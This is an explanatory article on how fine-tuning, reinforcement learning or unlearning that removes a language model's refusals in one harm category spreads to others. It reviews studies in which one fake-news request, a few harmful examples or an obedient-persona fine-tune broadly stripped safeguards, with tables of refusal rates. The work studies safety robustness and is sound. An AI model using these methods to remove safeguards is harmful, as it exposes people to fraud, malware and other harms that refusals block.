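# How weakening a language model's safety in one harm category spreads to other categories

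## What does it mean for lost safety to spread between harm categories?

A harm category is a class of disallowed request, such as fraud, malware or self-harm. When someone retrains a language model to comply with one category of harmful request, the model often stops refusing requests in other categories too. Cross-category spread is this loss of refusals in categories that the training did not target. Microsoft (2026) reported an extreme case in which training on a single request for a fake news article made 15 models more permissive in many other harm categories.

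This spread matters to anyone who wants to weaken a model's safety in one category on purpose. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, point out that medical advice may be harmful in some settings and essential in others, such as a medical chatbot. A clinic that retrains a model to give such advice does not want it to help with fraud too. How far the loss of safety spreads, and to which categories, is also evidence about how a model stores its refusals.

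### Refusal training and fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which teaches it little about which requests to decline. Refusals come mostly from a second stage, alignment. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a suitable refusal, and trains the model to make that refusal more probable. Preference training usually follows. People or another model compare several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the language model to make the preferred answer more probable. In a common variant, the developer trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

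More recent safety training aims for safe, helpful answers rather than flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method used for OpenAI's GPT-5. Its examples show the model reasoning over a written policy, and its reward penalises unsafe output in proportion to severity and credits any help that stays within the policy. A model trained this way may give a partial answer or a safer alternative where an older model would have refused, which makes refusals harder to count.

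Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples or rewards. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning on examples as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises the sum of −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ), where θ is the original weights, s the standing instructions, u the user's request and a the target answer. The sum covers only the new examples and has no term that rewards the model for keeping its old refusals, so a weight change that fits the new examples but breaks refusals elsewhere can score as well as one that preserves them.

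Qi and colleagues found that training on 100 harmful examples raised the share of test requests that received the most harmful grade of answer from 1.8% to 91.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 80.0% in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The examples came from a general collection of harmful requests, so the result shows how fragile refusals were in 2023, but not how far the loss would spread from a single category. Training on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with no harmful intent, also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate, from 5.5% to 31.8%.

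Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, aligned a version of Llama-2 themselves so that they could measure how well it still fitted its alignment examples during later fine-tuning. The more harmful data they mixed into that fine-tuning, the worse the model fitted those examples, which meant that its refusals were fading. Training on harmful data also improved its fit to harmful answers it had never seen, so its capacity to give harmful answers grew beyond the examples in the training set.

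Anyone who has the weights of an open model, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, can do this kind of fine-tuning directly. Customers of a fine-tuning service instead upload examples, and the provider trains and hosts the model without sharing the weights, so it can screen the data or change the training method. According to Huang and colleagues, providers seldom repeat the alignment afterwards, because doing so for every customer takes too much computation and may make the model worse at the customer's task.

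Access to such services has narrowed. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had not used its self-serve platform before. Active customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft, however, extended training on some older models for current customers, according to davevoutila (2026) in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. These changes don't affect open weights that people have already downloaded.

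### How benchmarks sort harms

Whether a loss of safety has spread from one harm category to another depends on where people draw the line between them. Researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests already sorted into categories.

The most detailed taxonomy in common use, from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), has 44 classes in four broad domains. The researchers merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and split up vague ones such as "illegal activities". Four of them then reviewed anything that fitted no class, and added or divided classes until everything fitted. Each class has ten requests, 440 in all. These equal numbers correct an imbalance in the older datasets, which had less than a third as many tests for self-harm as for fraud. An average over those datasets gives more weight to the categories with the most tests, including fraud,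 system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes.

HEx-PHI, the test set that Qi and colleagues made for their fine-tuning experiments, instead takes its 11 categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, with 30 requests in each. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) uses the same categories for its CatQA benchmark, with five subcategories per category and ten questions per subcategory, for a total of 550. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 14 categories to label more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, rather than questions alone, because a dangerous question paired with a safe answer can be harmless. A pair can have several labels.

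Many requests fit more than one harm category, so it makes sense to give them multiple labels. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give the example of a request for malware that steals personal data, which belongs equally under malware and privacy violation. Suppose a study weakens refusals by training a model on malware requests, including some like this one, and then finds that the model refuses fewer privacy requests. Part of that apparent spread is the result of training directly on privacy violations. Orgad and colleagues drop the overlapping requests before they test one category against another.

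Category boundaries also differ between benchmarks. In CatQA, financial fraud falls under economic harm, but phishing and identity theft fall under fraud and deception. Self-harm is a separate category in SORRY-Bench and BeaverTails, part of physical harm in HEx-PHI and CatQA, and partly covered by harassment and bullying in *HarmBench* (2024), which has seven broad categories. If a model stops refusing self-harm requests after training on harassment, the change therefore counts as spread under one scheme and as a loss within the trained category under another. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.408 between their labels for hate speech and discrimination, so even two categories in the same benchmark can be closely related. A loss of safety in a category distant from the trained one, such as hate speech after training on malware, is much better evidence of spread.

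### Measuring the spread

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues classify an answer by its content, regardless of tone. A response that gives substantial help counts as fulfilment even if it opens with an apology, and one that opens with "Sure" but gives nothing useful counts as a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge, usually another language model. Under the SORRY-Bench definitions, the two rates add up to 100%. Under other definitions they may not, because a garbled reply or a safe partial answer is neither a refusal nor harmful.

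The measured rate of harmful answers depends a good deal on the judging method. In Qi and colleagues' tests of the Alpaca-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, 44.55% of answers contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. When GPT-4 scored the answers against the usage policy, 31.8% got the worst score. Comparing rates before and after training within one study is therefore safer than comparing levels across studies.

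The spread ratio is the fall in refusal rate in an untrained category divided by the fall in the trained one. It is not a standard measure, but readers can calculate it from the refusal rates that many studies publish. In an invented example, a model refuses 90% of fraud requests and 90% of malware requests. After someone trains it to comply with fraud requests, it refuses 10% of fraud requests and 50% of malware requests. The refusal rate fell by 40 percentage points for malware and 80 for fraud, so the ratio is 40/80, or 0.5. A ratio of 0 means no spread, and a ratio of 1 means the refusal rate fell as much in the untrained category as in the trained one. The ratio is negative when refusals in the untrained category increase.

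Measuring lost safety in percentage points can mislead when a category starts with a low refusal rate. If the invented model had initially refused only 20% of requests for legal advice, it could lose at most 20 points there, and the ratio could not exceed 0.25 even if the model stopped refusing them entirely. Real models' starting refusal rates differ widely between categories. Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that all but a handful refused most harassment-related requests, while only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Qi and colleagues left legal and medical advice out of HEx-PHI because the OpenAI models they tried mostly answered such requests anyway.

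Mushtaq and colleagues provide a case with real numbers. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to stop producing refusals in a category they label "safety", and measured six other categories before and after. Two of the six show the difference between points and shares:

| Category | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Points lost | Spread ratio | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
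| Safety (trained) | 94.0% | 36.55% | 57.45 | – | 61% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 57.0 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.5 | 0.32 | 66% |

Privacy was only lightly affected as measured by the spread ratio, but it lost a larger share of its refusals than bias did, and a slightly larger share than the category the training targeted. Any account of spread should include both the change in percentage points, which measures how much more harmful material the model now gives out, and the share of refusals lost, which measures how much of the original safeguard was lost.

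Small test sets make either figure noisy. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per class, so one changed answer moves a class's refusal rate by ten points, and the standard error is about 16 points when the true rate is 50%. With HEx-PHI's 30 requests per class, the standard error at that rate is about 9 points. A pattern across many classes can be reliable even if each class's figure is noisy.

Fine-tuning also weakens safety regardless of the data. Qi and colleagues found that harmless training sets weakened some categories more than others. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the more affected in both of their models. So if a model refuses fewer fraud requests after training on hate speech, the hate speech may have had little to do with it. Fine-tuning a control model for as long on harmless data shows how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

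### Three hypotheses about refusal

The first possibility is that refusal is one shared disposition, in which any kind of harmful request triggers the same tendency to decline. Weakening that tendency with fraud requests would weaken it for every category. The loss should then spread almost completely and evenly, with ratios close to 1 for both near and distant categories, at least where the starting rates are similar.

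If refusal were instead a set of separate skills, the model would have learned to decline fraud from examples about fraud and malware from examples about malware, and unlearning one would leave the other in place. Ratios should then be near 0 once the overlapping requests are removed from the data and a control has accounted for the general degradation caused by fine-tuning.

The remaining possibility is that refusals in different categories share a core but also have category-specific parts. Spread should then be large, but greater between some pairs of categories than others. It should also be possible to contain with effort, for instance by mixing retained refusals into the training data. These are examples of the model declining requests in the categories that should stay protected. They would be almost unnecessary if refusal were a separate skill in each category. If refusal were a single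 disposition, they should work badly, because examples that restored refusals of malware would tend to restore refusals of fraud too.

These predictions are harder to tell apart in practice. Heavy training can drive refusals to zero in every category, which makes a mixture look like a single disposition, so moderate training is more informative. If the loss of safety stays within one category, that doesn't prove the categories were separate before fine-tuning, because the network may have learned to distinguish fraud from malware during it.

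Researchers therefore also look inside the model. As it processes text, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, and a refusal direction is one along which refused and answered requests differ. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) proposed that a single such direction accounts for refusal and tested this on 100 harmful requests from ten categories.

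Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to strengthen the behaviour associated with that direction. It doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the steering stops. Researchers can steer for one category at a time, as *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) does with the categories of CatQA. That study paired each harmful question with a harmless one worded as similarly as possible. Without such pairs, a direction meant to represent harmful malware requests might only represent talk about software.

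In ablation, a researcher removes a direction from a model's activations or weights and observes which behaviours fail. Orgad and colleagues use a similar method, setting selected weights to zero, and compare it to the study of brain lesions. They note that if a behaviour disappears with the weights, the weights were necessary for it but may not be the whole mechanism. Likewise, if removing one direction ends refusals in every category, all those refusals depended on it, but separate detectors for fraud, malware and other harms could still feed into it.

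## Can training on one kind of harm remove refusals across all the others?

Training on one kind of harm can remove most refusals in all the other categories that researchers have tested, at least in open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. The clearest case is a 2026 experiment in which the training data contained only one request. Earlier experiments mixed many kinds of harm in the training data, so they couldn't show whether the loss of refusals had spread between categories or came from training on each category directly.

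### Early experiments with mixed harms

In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid most refusals by training on far fewer than 100 harmful examples. Ten examples raised the share of test requests that received answers graded most harmful from under 2% in both models to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fifty examples raised Llama-2's share to 80.3%, and using 100 made no further difference. Harmfulness scores rose in all 11 categories of the HEx-PHI benchmark.

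This is limited evidence of spread because the training examples and part of the test set came from the same general collection, gathered by Anthropic, although no request appeared in both. The results on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions compiled by another team, are better evidence that the loss of refusals went beyond the training data. After training on 100 examples, 85.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on AdvBench and 95.6% of Llama-2's contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 0.4% and 0% before. But AdvBench also mixes many harms, so it can't isolate spread from one category to another.

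In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained models on ten short conversations they had written, in which the model took on an obedient persona and carried out harmless requests. After this training, and with the persona still in the system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers graded most harmful to 87.3% of harmful requests, and Llama-2 to as many as 72.1%. With the persona but no training, both models gave such answers to 0% of the requests. None of the ten conversations belonged to a harm category, so the models must have learned general obedience rather than compliance with a particular harm such as fraud or malware.

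Ordinary harmless data did less damage, and refusals weakened most in the same few categories, such as malware and fraud, with every harmless training set, including Dolly (a second collection of everyday instructions) and LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images). Qi and colleagues ruled out random noise because the pattern kept recurring. They suggested that developers may have given some categories more safety training than others, or that the text the models first learned from may have covered the categories unevenly. Either explanation would make some refusals weaker than others from the start. Even without a separate skill for each category, a single tendency to refuse would produce the same pattern if requests for campaign material triggered it more weakly than requests for violence.

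### A single request for a fake news article

*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed the doubt about mixed training data by using only one request, for a fake news article. The researchers describe the request as relatively mild because it involves no violence, illegal activity or explicit content. They used reinforcement learning to train 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion weights, from six families. Each model wrote its own answers to the request, and the training reinforced those that another model scored highly. The researchers supplied no example answers, so the models had no harmful text to imitate.

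On SORRY-Bench, the benchmark with 44 harm categories, the average attack success rate across the 15 models rose from 43% to 92%. After training, the models' rates ranged from 76% to 98%. Several models refused few requests even before training. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen-7B, for instance, answered 78% of them. The effect is easier to see in models that began with stronger safeguards, such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate rose from 26% to 97.5%.

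Russinovich and colleagues published category-level results for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its overall compliance rate rose from 13% to 93%. Before the training it complied with no requests in 25 of the 44 categories, and afterwards it complied with at least 90% of requests in 37. The table gives some of the results, with the spread ratio and the share of refusals lost calculated from the published rates.

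| Category | Attack success before | Attack success after | Spread ratio | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news (trained) | 20% | 100% | – | 100% |
| System intrusion | 0% | 100% | 1.25 | 100% |
| Malware | 0% | 90% | 1.13 | 90% |
| Fraud | 0% | 90% | 1.13 | 90% |
| Self-harm | 10% | 80% | 0.88 | 78% |
| Terrorism | 0% | 70% | 0.88 | 70% |
| Sexual crimes | 0% | 60% | 0.75 | 60% |
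| Violations of personal data | 0% | 60% | 0.75 | 60% |
| Legal advice | 50% | 100% | 0.63 | 100% |
| Medical advice | 70% | 100% | 0.38 | 100% |

Medical advice has the lowest ratio in the table only because the model already answered 70% of those requests. Religion and ethical belief both started at 60%, and sexually explicit content at 50%. These starting rates are high partly because of what SORRY-Bench counts as harmful. The *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) lists legal advice and advice on adult content as categories that users may consider permissible and leave out. The dataset no longer includes a 45th category, impersonation, partly because most models more or less complied with those requests.

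GPT-OSS-20B refused 374 of 430 requests outside the fake news category before the training and 31 after it. Its refusal rate fell by about 80 percentage points in these untrained categories, the same as in the trained one, and the average spread ratio was 1.0.

Results on other benchmarks were similar, except on StrongREJECT. On AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to between 91% and 96%. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests in six categories, its result rose from 0.2% to only 46%. The StrongREJECT judge scores each answer between 0 and 1 for how far it complies, so part of the gap may come from vague or incomplete answers rather than refusals. After training, GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest StrongREJECT result of the 15 models, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, at 72%.

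The researchers also trained the same models on a varied set of harmful requests from AdvBench. They scored each model by multiplying its attack success rate by the share of its general ability that it had kept. The scores averaged 81% with the varied set and 79% with the single request. This small difference suggests that a model doesn't have to unlearn its refusals category by category, since the varied set should then have had a large advantage.

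Damage to the models' general abilities can't explain the loss of refusals either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, no model lost more than three points after training on the single request. Some models did get worse at following detailed instructions. On IFEval, which tests this, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama-8B fell from 59% to 25%.

Microsoft, where the researchers work, points out that current alignment meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments, and does not conclude from the experiment that alignment is ineffective. The experiment tests what happens when someone retrains a model against its safeguards.

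### A narrow request with a general reward

The request was narrow, but the scoring favoured harmful compliance of any kind, marked down refusals, and had no criteria specific to fake news. The models received only the scores, so what they learned depended on how their high-scoring answers differed from their low-scoring ones. In a model that usually refuses, the most obvious difference is whether an answer complies. Reinforcement learning of this kind may therefore act quite directly on the choice between complying and refusing. Fine-tuning on example answers also affects that choice, but it teaches the model the subject matter and wording of the examples as well.

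The training also did not reward the models for continuing to refuse other harmful requests. Even so, a model with a fully separate refusal skill for each category should have kept most of its refusals, because learning to comply with fake news requests would not have affected its skill at declining malware requests. The results are strong evidence against fully separate skills, but weaker evidence that refusal is a single disposition. A model whose refusals had a shared core and some category-specific parts might also stop refusing in every category if the training damaged the core and did not reinforce the specific parts. Separating those two possibilities would require an experiment that rewards models for complying with fake news requests and refusing all other harmful requests.

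Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses safety behaviours that the categories share. They also found that one of the models came to rate harmful requests as less harmful. But they report no comparison run with a harmless request, so it is hard to know how much of the loss of refusals came from rewarding harmful answers and how much from rewarding direct, detailed answers without refusals. Qi and colleagues' obedience experiment suggests that rewarding direct answers could account for a large part of the loss, although it used different models and a different kind of training.

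The training was also heavy enough to hide differences between categories, since by the end GPT-OSS-20B complied with every fake news request in the benchmark. Compliance rates from partway through training would show whether refusals declined in all categories together or in one after another.

### The limits of ten requests per category

Each rate in the table rests on the ten requests that Xie and colleagues included for that category. (Russinovich and colleagues list 450 requests in 45 categories in their appendix, but their results match the current version, with 440 requests in 44 categories. The overall rate of 13.2% before training, for example, is 58 out of 440.)

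Ten requests give only a rough estimate of how often a model complies with requests in a category. Suppose the model would comply with a fixed share of all possible requests in the category, and the benchmark's ten are a random sample of them. If the model complies with all n requests in a sample, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, by the Wilson method, is n/(n + 3.84), which is 72% for ten requests. If it complies with none of the ten, the upper end is 28%. A model that complies with 10 out of 10 could therefore still refuse more than a quarter of requests in that category, and one that complies with 0 out of 10 could already have been answering more than a quarter. Raising the lower limit to 95% would take harmful answers to 73 out of 73 requests.

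A rise from 0% to 100%, as in system intrusion, is still far too large to be sampling error. Comparisons between categories after training are much less reliable. The confidence interval for sexual crimes, at 6 out of 10, is 31% to 83%, which overlaps with the interval for a category at 100%. The overall result is more reliable because it pools all 440 requests, with an interval of about 90% to 95%.

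The few remaining refusals seem concentrated in certain categories. If GPT-OSS-20B had a true rate of 93% in every category, the chance of two or more of the 44 categories scoring 60% or lower would be only about 1%. Sexual crimes and violations of personal data both scored that low, and terrorism was next lowest at 70%.

The type of task may also matter. All five SORRY-Bench categories of insulting, obscene, libellous or threatening words reached 100%, while the eight with "crimes" in their names averaged 85%. Requests for offensive wording, like the fake news request, ask for a piece of writing, whereas many requests about crimes ask for help in committing them. This grouping was chosen after the results were known, so it needs further testing. If the pattern held up in other models, it would be evidence that refusals are partly shared across categories and partly specific to each, rather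 than the result of a single disposition.

### Weaker spread in image generators

Russinovich and colleagues also retrained an image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that another team had trained to avoid harmful images. They rewarded it for more harmful output on 200 requests for sexual content. The share of sexual test requests that produced a harmful image rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Harmful output rose less, and less consistently, for requests involving violence or disturbing scenes. The pattern was similar after training on only ten sexual requests.

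Retraining a language model often seems to change its behaviour rather than add knowledge. The model learned about malware, fraud and other harms from its original training text, and its refusals keep it from using that knowledge. Once the refusals are gone, the knowledge becomes available in every category. An image generator, by contrast, may never have learned to depict some harmful subjects well, and its safety training may have partly suppressed the concepts themselves. Further training on sexual images would not teach it the violent concepts it lacks.

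The explanation fits the language models well. They can't have learned to write malware from a request for a fake news article, so they must have had the ability already. The part about image generators is plausible but untested. A useful check would be how readily Stable Diffusion produced violent and disturbing images before its safety training. If it did so easily, a lack of concepts in the original model would be a poor explanation, although the safety training could still have suppressed them.

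Other differences between the two experiments could also have weakened the spread. A language model can decline many kinds of request in much the same way, with an apology and a short explanation. The image generator produces a picture whatever the request, so it has no shared refusal behavior for training to remove. The rewards also differed, because a classifier scored the images for harmfulness, whereas the language models' scores also depended on how well an answer followed the request. The generator could raise its score on sexual requests by adding more sexual content, which would teach it little about violence.

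The classifier that scored the training images also judged the final images, so some of the increase for sexual content may come from images that happen to suit that classifier. The language models' results don't have this weakness, because the benchmarks used different judges from the one that scored the training answers.

### General harmful examples and coding requests

Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, without any reward, also leads to broad losses of refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three harmful training sets of 300 examples each on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming. Two sets contained harmful requests about code and cybersecurity, and the third, LLM-LAT, contained general harmful requests with compliant answers. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set in the same way, then tested all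 three copies on three benchmarks of harmful coding requests.

Training on the general set did the most damage on every benchmark, raising attack success from 26% to 97% on RMCBench, from 31% to 92% on MalwareBench, and from 8% to 98% on a set of cybersecurity requests from HarmBench. This suggests that the general examples weakened something that refusals of coding requests also depend on. If the model used a separate skill to refuse harmful coding requests, training on such requests should have weakened that skill most.

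This is weaker evidence of spread than the fake news experiment. A general collection of harmful requests may well include some about hacking or malware, so part of the damage may have come from direct training. The training sets may also differ in how extreme the requests are and how fully the answers comply, and either difference could matter more than the subject. The comparison covers only one model, but it shows that screening training data for malicious code alone could miss the examples that did the most damage to the model's refusals of malicious coding requests.

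Tian and colleagues then trained four more models on the general set. Across all five models and the three benchmarks, the average attack success rate rose from 52% to 95%. Some of these models already refused few harmful requests before this training. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 82% of the RMCBench requests, so its rate there could rise by at most 18 points, and it rose by 10. The judge counted an answer as a successful attack if it engaged with the harmful request, even if it did not give clearly severe help. Qi and colleagues counted only the worst grade, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

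The same training also made the five models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones, their average rate of full refusal rose from 4% to 59%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful fine-tuning simply weakens one general tendency to refuse, because refusals of safe requests should then have become rarer, as refusals of harmful requests did.

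## Why does the spread depend on which category is weakened?

Removing a model's refusals in some harm categories can weaken its refusals elsewhere far more than removing them in others, even when the model and method stay the same. Mushtaq and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B to stop refusing physical safety requests, and it also lost most of its cybersecurity refusals. A version trained to stop refusing cybersecurity requests kept about two-thirds of its physical safety refusals and nearly all of its refusals in most other categories. The most likely reason is that the physical safety data covered a wider range of requests, but the experiments can't rule out a cause specific to physical safety.

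### Two ways to remove refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues measured refusals by two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, in seven categories: cybersecurity, physical safety, bias, toxicity, privacy, medical and legal advice, and sensitive content such as nudity and gore.

The researchers' main method, refusal unlearning, needs no harmful answers as training data. They collected a model's own refusals in one category and trained the model to make them less probable. The training has less effect on a refusal as its probability falls further below its level in the original model, which helps protect the model's other abilities. The training doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

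They compared unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers from models without safety training. If refusals in other categories also disappear after unlearning, harmful content in the training data can't be the cause.

The cybersecurity requests came from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of requests for help with cyberattacks and with abusing code interpreters. The physical safety requests came from several general safety benchmarks, including StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. The researchers had GPT-3.5 sort the requests in those benchmarks and kept the ones it labelled as physical safety. Each training set had roughly 600 to 700 requests, so the amount of data can't explain much of the difference between the two categories.

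### The results for Mistral

The table gives Mistral's refusal rates before and after unlearning, with the spread ratios and shares of refusals lost calculated from them.

| Category | Before | After cybersecurity training | Spread ratio | Share lost | After physical safety training | Spread ratio | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | trained | 91% | 10% | 0.99 | 85% |
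| Physical safety | 94% | 64% | 0.49 | 32% | 36.55% | trained | 61% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 0.03 | 2% | 39.5% | 0.99 | 59% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 0.02 | 1% | 96.5% | 0.06 | 4% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.10 | 14% | 16.7% | 0.51 | 64% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 0.00 | 0% | 9.5% | 0.32 | 66% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | −0.01 | −4% | 16.7% | 0.11 | 27% |

Physical safety training spread more to other categories than cybersecurity training did. Cybersecurity training lowered refusals by 61 points in its own category and 30 points in physical safety, a spread ratio of 30/61, or 0.49. Physical safety training lowered refusals by 57.45 points in its own category and 57 points in cybersecurity, a ratio of 0.99. The average ratio over the six untrained categories was 0.10 after cybersecurity training and 0.50 after physical safety training. Refusals in the trained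 category fell by about the same amount each time, so the difference doesn't come from training harder on physical safety.

Training that weakened Mistral's physical safety removed a larger share of its cybersecurity refusals (85%) than of its physical safety refusals (61%). Mistral refused only 67% of cybersecurity requests before this training, so a fall of 57 points left it refusing 10%.

Low starting refusal rates hide some of the damage to privacy and sensitive content. After physical safety training, the ratio for sensitive content would have been only 0.40 even if the model had lost all its refusals in that category. The model lost a slightly larger share of its refusals for medical and legal advice, and for privacy, than for the trained category.

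The cybersecurity test had only 100 requests. If the physical safety test was about as large, the standard errors of the two main ratios are between 0.10 and 0.14, and the difference between 0.49 and 0.99 is probably too large to be due to chance. The study does not report how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

For bias and toxicity, the judge scored whether an answer was biased or toxic, not whether the model refused. A typical bias question describes two people of different religions and asks which one did something wrong, without giving enough information to tell. Answering that it is unclear counts as a refusal, so the large fall in the bias category means that Mistral named one of the people much more often. Unlearning may have suppressed non-committal answers in general, along with refusals of dangerous requests. In the toxicity test, a model could answer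 every prompt politely and still score 100%, so the steady score there isn't good evidence that refusals survived.

Mushtaq and colleagues also used XSTest to measure refusals of harmless requests. Mistral's rate fell from 42% to 34.5% after physical safety training but rose slightly, to 44.5%, after cybersecurity training. This suggests that only the physical safety training weakened a general tendency to refuse. These results contrast with Tian and colleagues' finding that refusals of harmless requests became much more common after training on general harmful examples. The two studies used different training methods and mostly different models, and neither result explains the other.

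Fine-tuning Mistral on harmful answers produced a similar asymmetry, so the asymmetry is not specific to unlearning. The ratio was 0.32 from cybersecurity to physical safety and 0.73 in the other direction.

### Where Qwen agrees

Qwen started with stronger refusals, at 93% for cybersecurity and 98% for physical safety. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered the cybersecurity rate to 10% but the physical safety rate only to 91%, a spread ratio of 0.08. No untrained category's refusal rate fell by more than about ten points. Unlearning physical safety refusals lowered the physical safety rate to 18% and the cybersecurity rate to 13%, a spread ratio of 1.00.

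Weakening physical safety refusals also removed most cybersecurity refusals in both models and with both methods, with ratios between 0.73 and 1.04. When cybersecurity refusals were weakened instead, the ratios for physical safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.49. The models differed more in the remaining categories. After unlearning physical safety refusals, Mistral lost about two-thirds of its refusals for privacy and for medical and legal advice, while Qwen lost only about a fifth. The refusal rate for toxicity barely changed in Mistral but fell from 100% to 71% in Qwen.

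The two Qwen versions were trained differently, which complicates the comparison. For cybersecurity, the researchers trained a small set of added weights, as they did for both Mistral versions. When they tried this for physical safety, Qwen sometimes refused in computer code. When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, for example, it imitated a web server's "forbidden" message. The researchers then retrained all of Qwen's weights instead, which may have spread the damage more widely. Mistral is the fairer test of the asymmetry because its two versions had the same kind of training.

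### Overlap between categories inside the model

Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the difference to some categories overlapping more than others in the model's activations. They ran 200 requests from each category through the original model and recorded the activations at the last word fragment of each request. They then found the direction along which the cybersecurity activations varied most, did the same for physical safety, and measured how closely the activations for other categories lined up with each direction.

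The researchers measured alignment with cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction aligned mainly with physical safety requests, while the physical safety direction aligned with requests in all the other categories. This matches the broad pattern of lost refusals. The researchers made the comparison on the model before unlearning, so a measure like this might help predict which categories are at risk.

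The evidence that overlap between categories explains the spread is so far only a match between two interventions and two sets of similarities, which many other explanations could also fit. Overlap accounts better for which categories lost refusals than for how many they lost. Cybersecurity and physical safety overlapped whichever of the two supplied the direction, but the spread ratio from physical safety to cybersecurity was twice the ratio in the other direction. Physical safety also overlapped with toxicity, where Mistral's score hardly changed, although the scoring method may explain this.

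The direction may also represent something other than harm. The researchers didn't subtract matched harmless requests, and most of the categories came from different datasets, so two sets of requests could have similar representations in the model because they are worded alike. The analysis also used only one of Mistral's 32 layers, layer 5. The researchers chose it because earlier work suggested that models begin computing whether to refuse at about that depth.

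Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found that the choice of layer can matter a great deal. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on bad financial advice or insecure code, which can lead to emergent misalignment, or broadly malicious or deceptive behaviour on unrelated topics. Before training, they measured how far the activations for each test question overlapped with those for the training questions. Afterwards, they measured how closely the change in each test question's activations resembled the changes for the training questions.

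Overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how similarly training changed activations for different inputs at the middle layer, but only 26% at the final layer. Overlap with random directions accounted for less than 5% at either layer. This is good evidence that training changes a model's activations in similar ways for inputs it already represented similarly. It supports Mushtaq and colleagues' explanation only indirectly, because the study measured changes in activations rather than lost refusals, and neither layer was an early one.

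### Broad and narrow training data

A simpler explanation is that "physical safety" was a broader category than cybersecurity. Its requests came from several benchmarks with different aims and styles, whereas the cybersecurity requests all came from one. Training on varied requests has to change whatever the model's refusals of them have in common, while training on uniform requests can produce a change that applies mainly to their subject and wording.

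The physical safety data may have included responses that most people wouldn't call refusals. The original Qwen gave a sensible warning when asked about the fork and the wall socket, and the scoring rules counted harmless answers to harmful requests as refusals. Unlearning such warnings could weaken many kinds of caution.

Some training and test requests may also have overlapped directly. The study's appendix lists Do-Not-Answer among the benchmarks that GPT-3.5 sorted, although the main text leaves it out. The tests for privacy, medical and legal advice, and sensitive content all came from Do-Not-Answer. GPT-3.5 had to put each request in exactly one category, so requests that fitted both physical safety and medical advice, for example, could have ended up in the training data. This overlap wouldn't explain the loss of cybersecurity refusals, because the cybersecurity test requests came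 from CyberSecEval.

Tian and colleagues' results also fit the breadth explanation, because their general harmful examples weakened refusals of coding requests more than harmful coding examples did. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training one model on a varied set of cybersecurity requests and another on an equally large but uniform set of physical safety requests. If the explanation is right, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse.

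### Even spread after reward training

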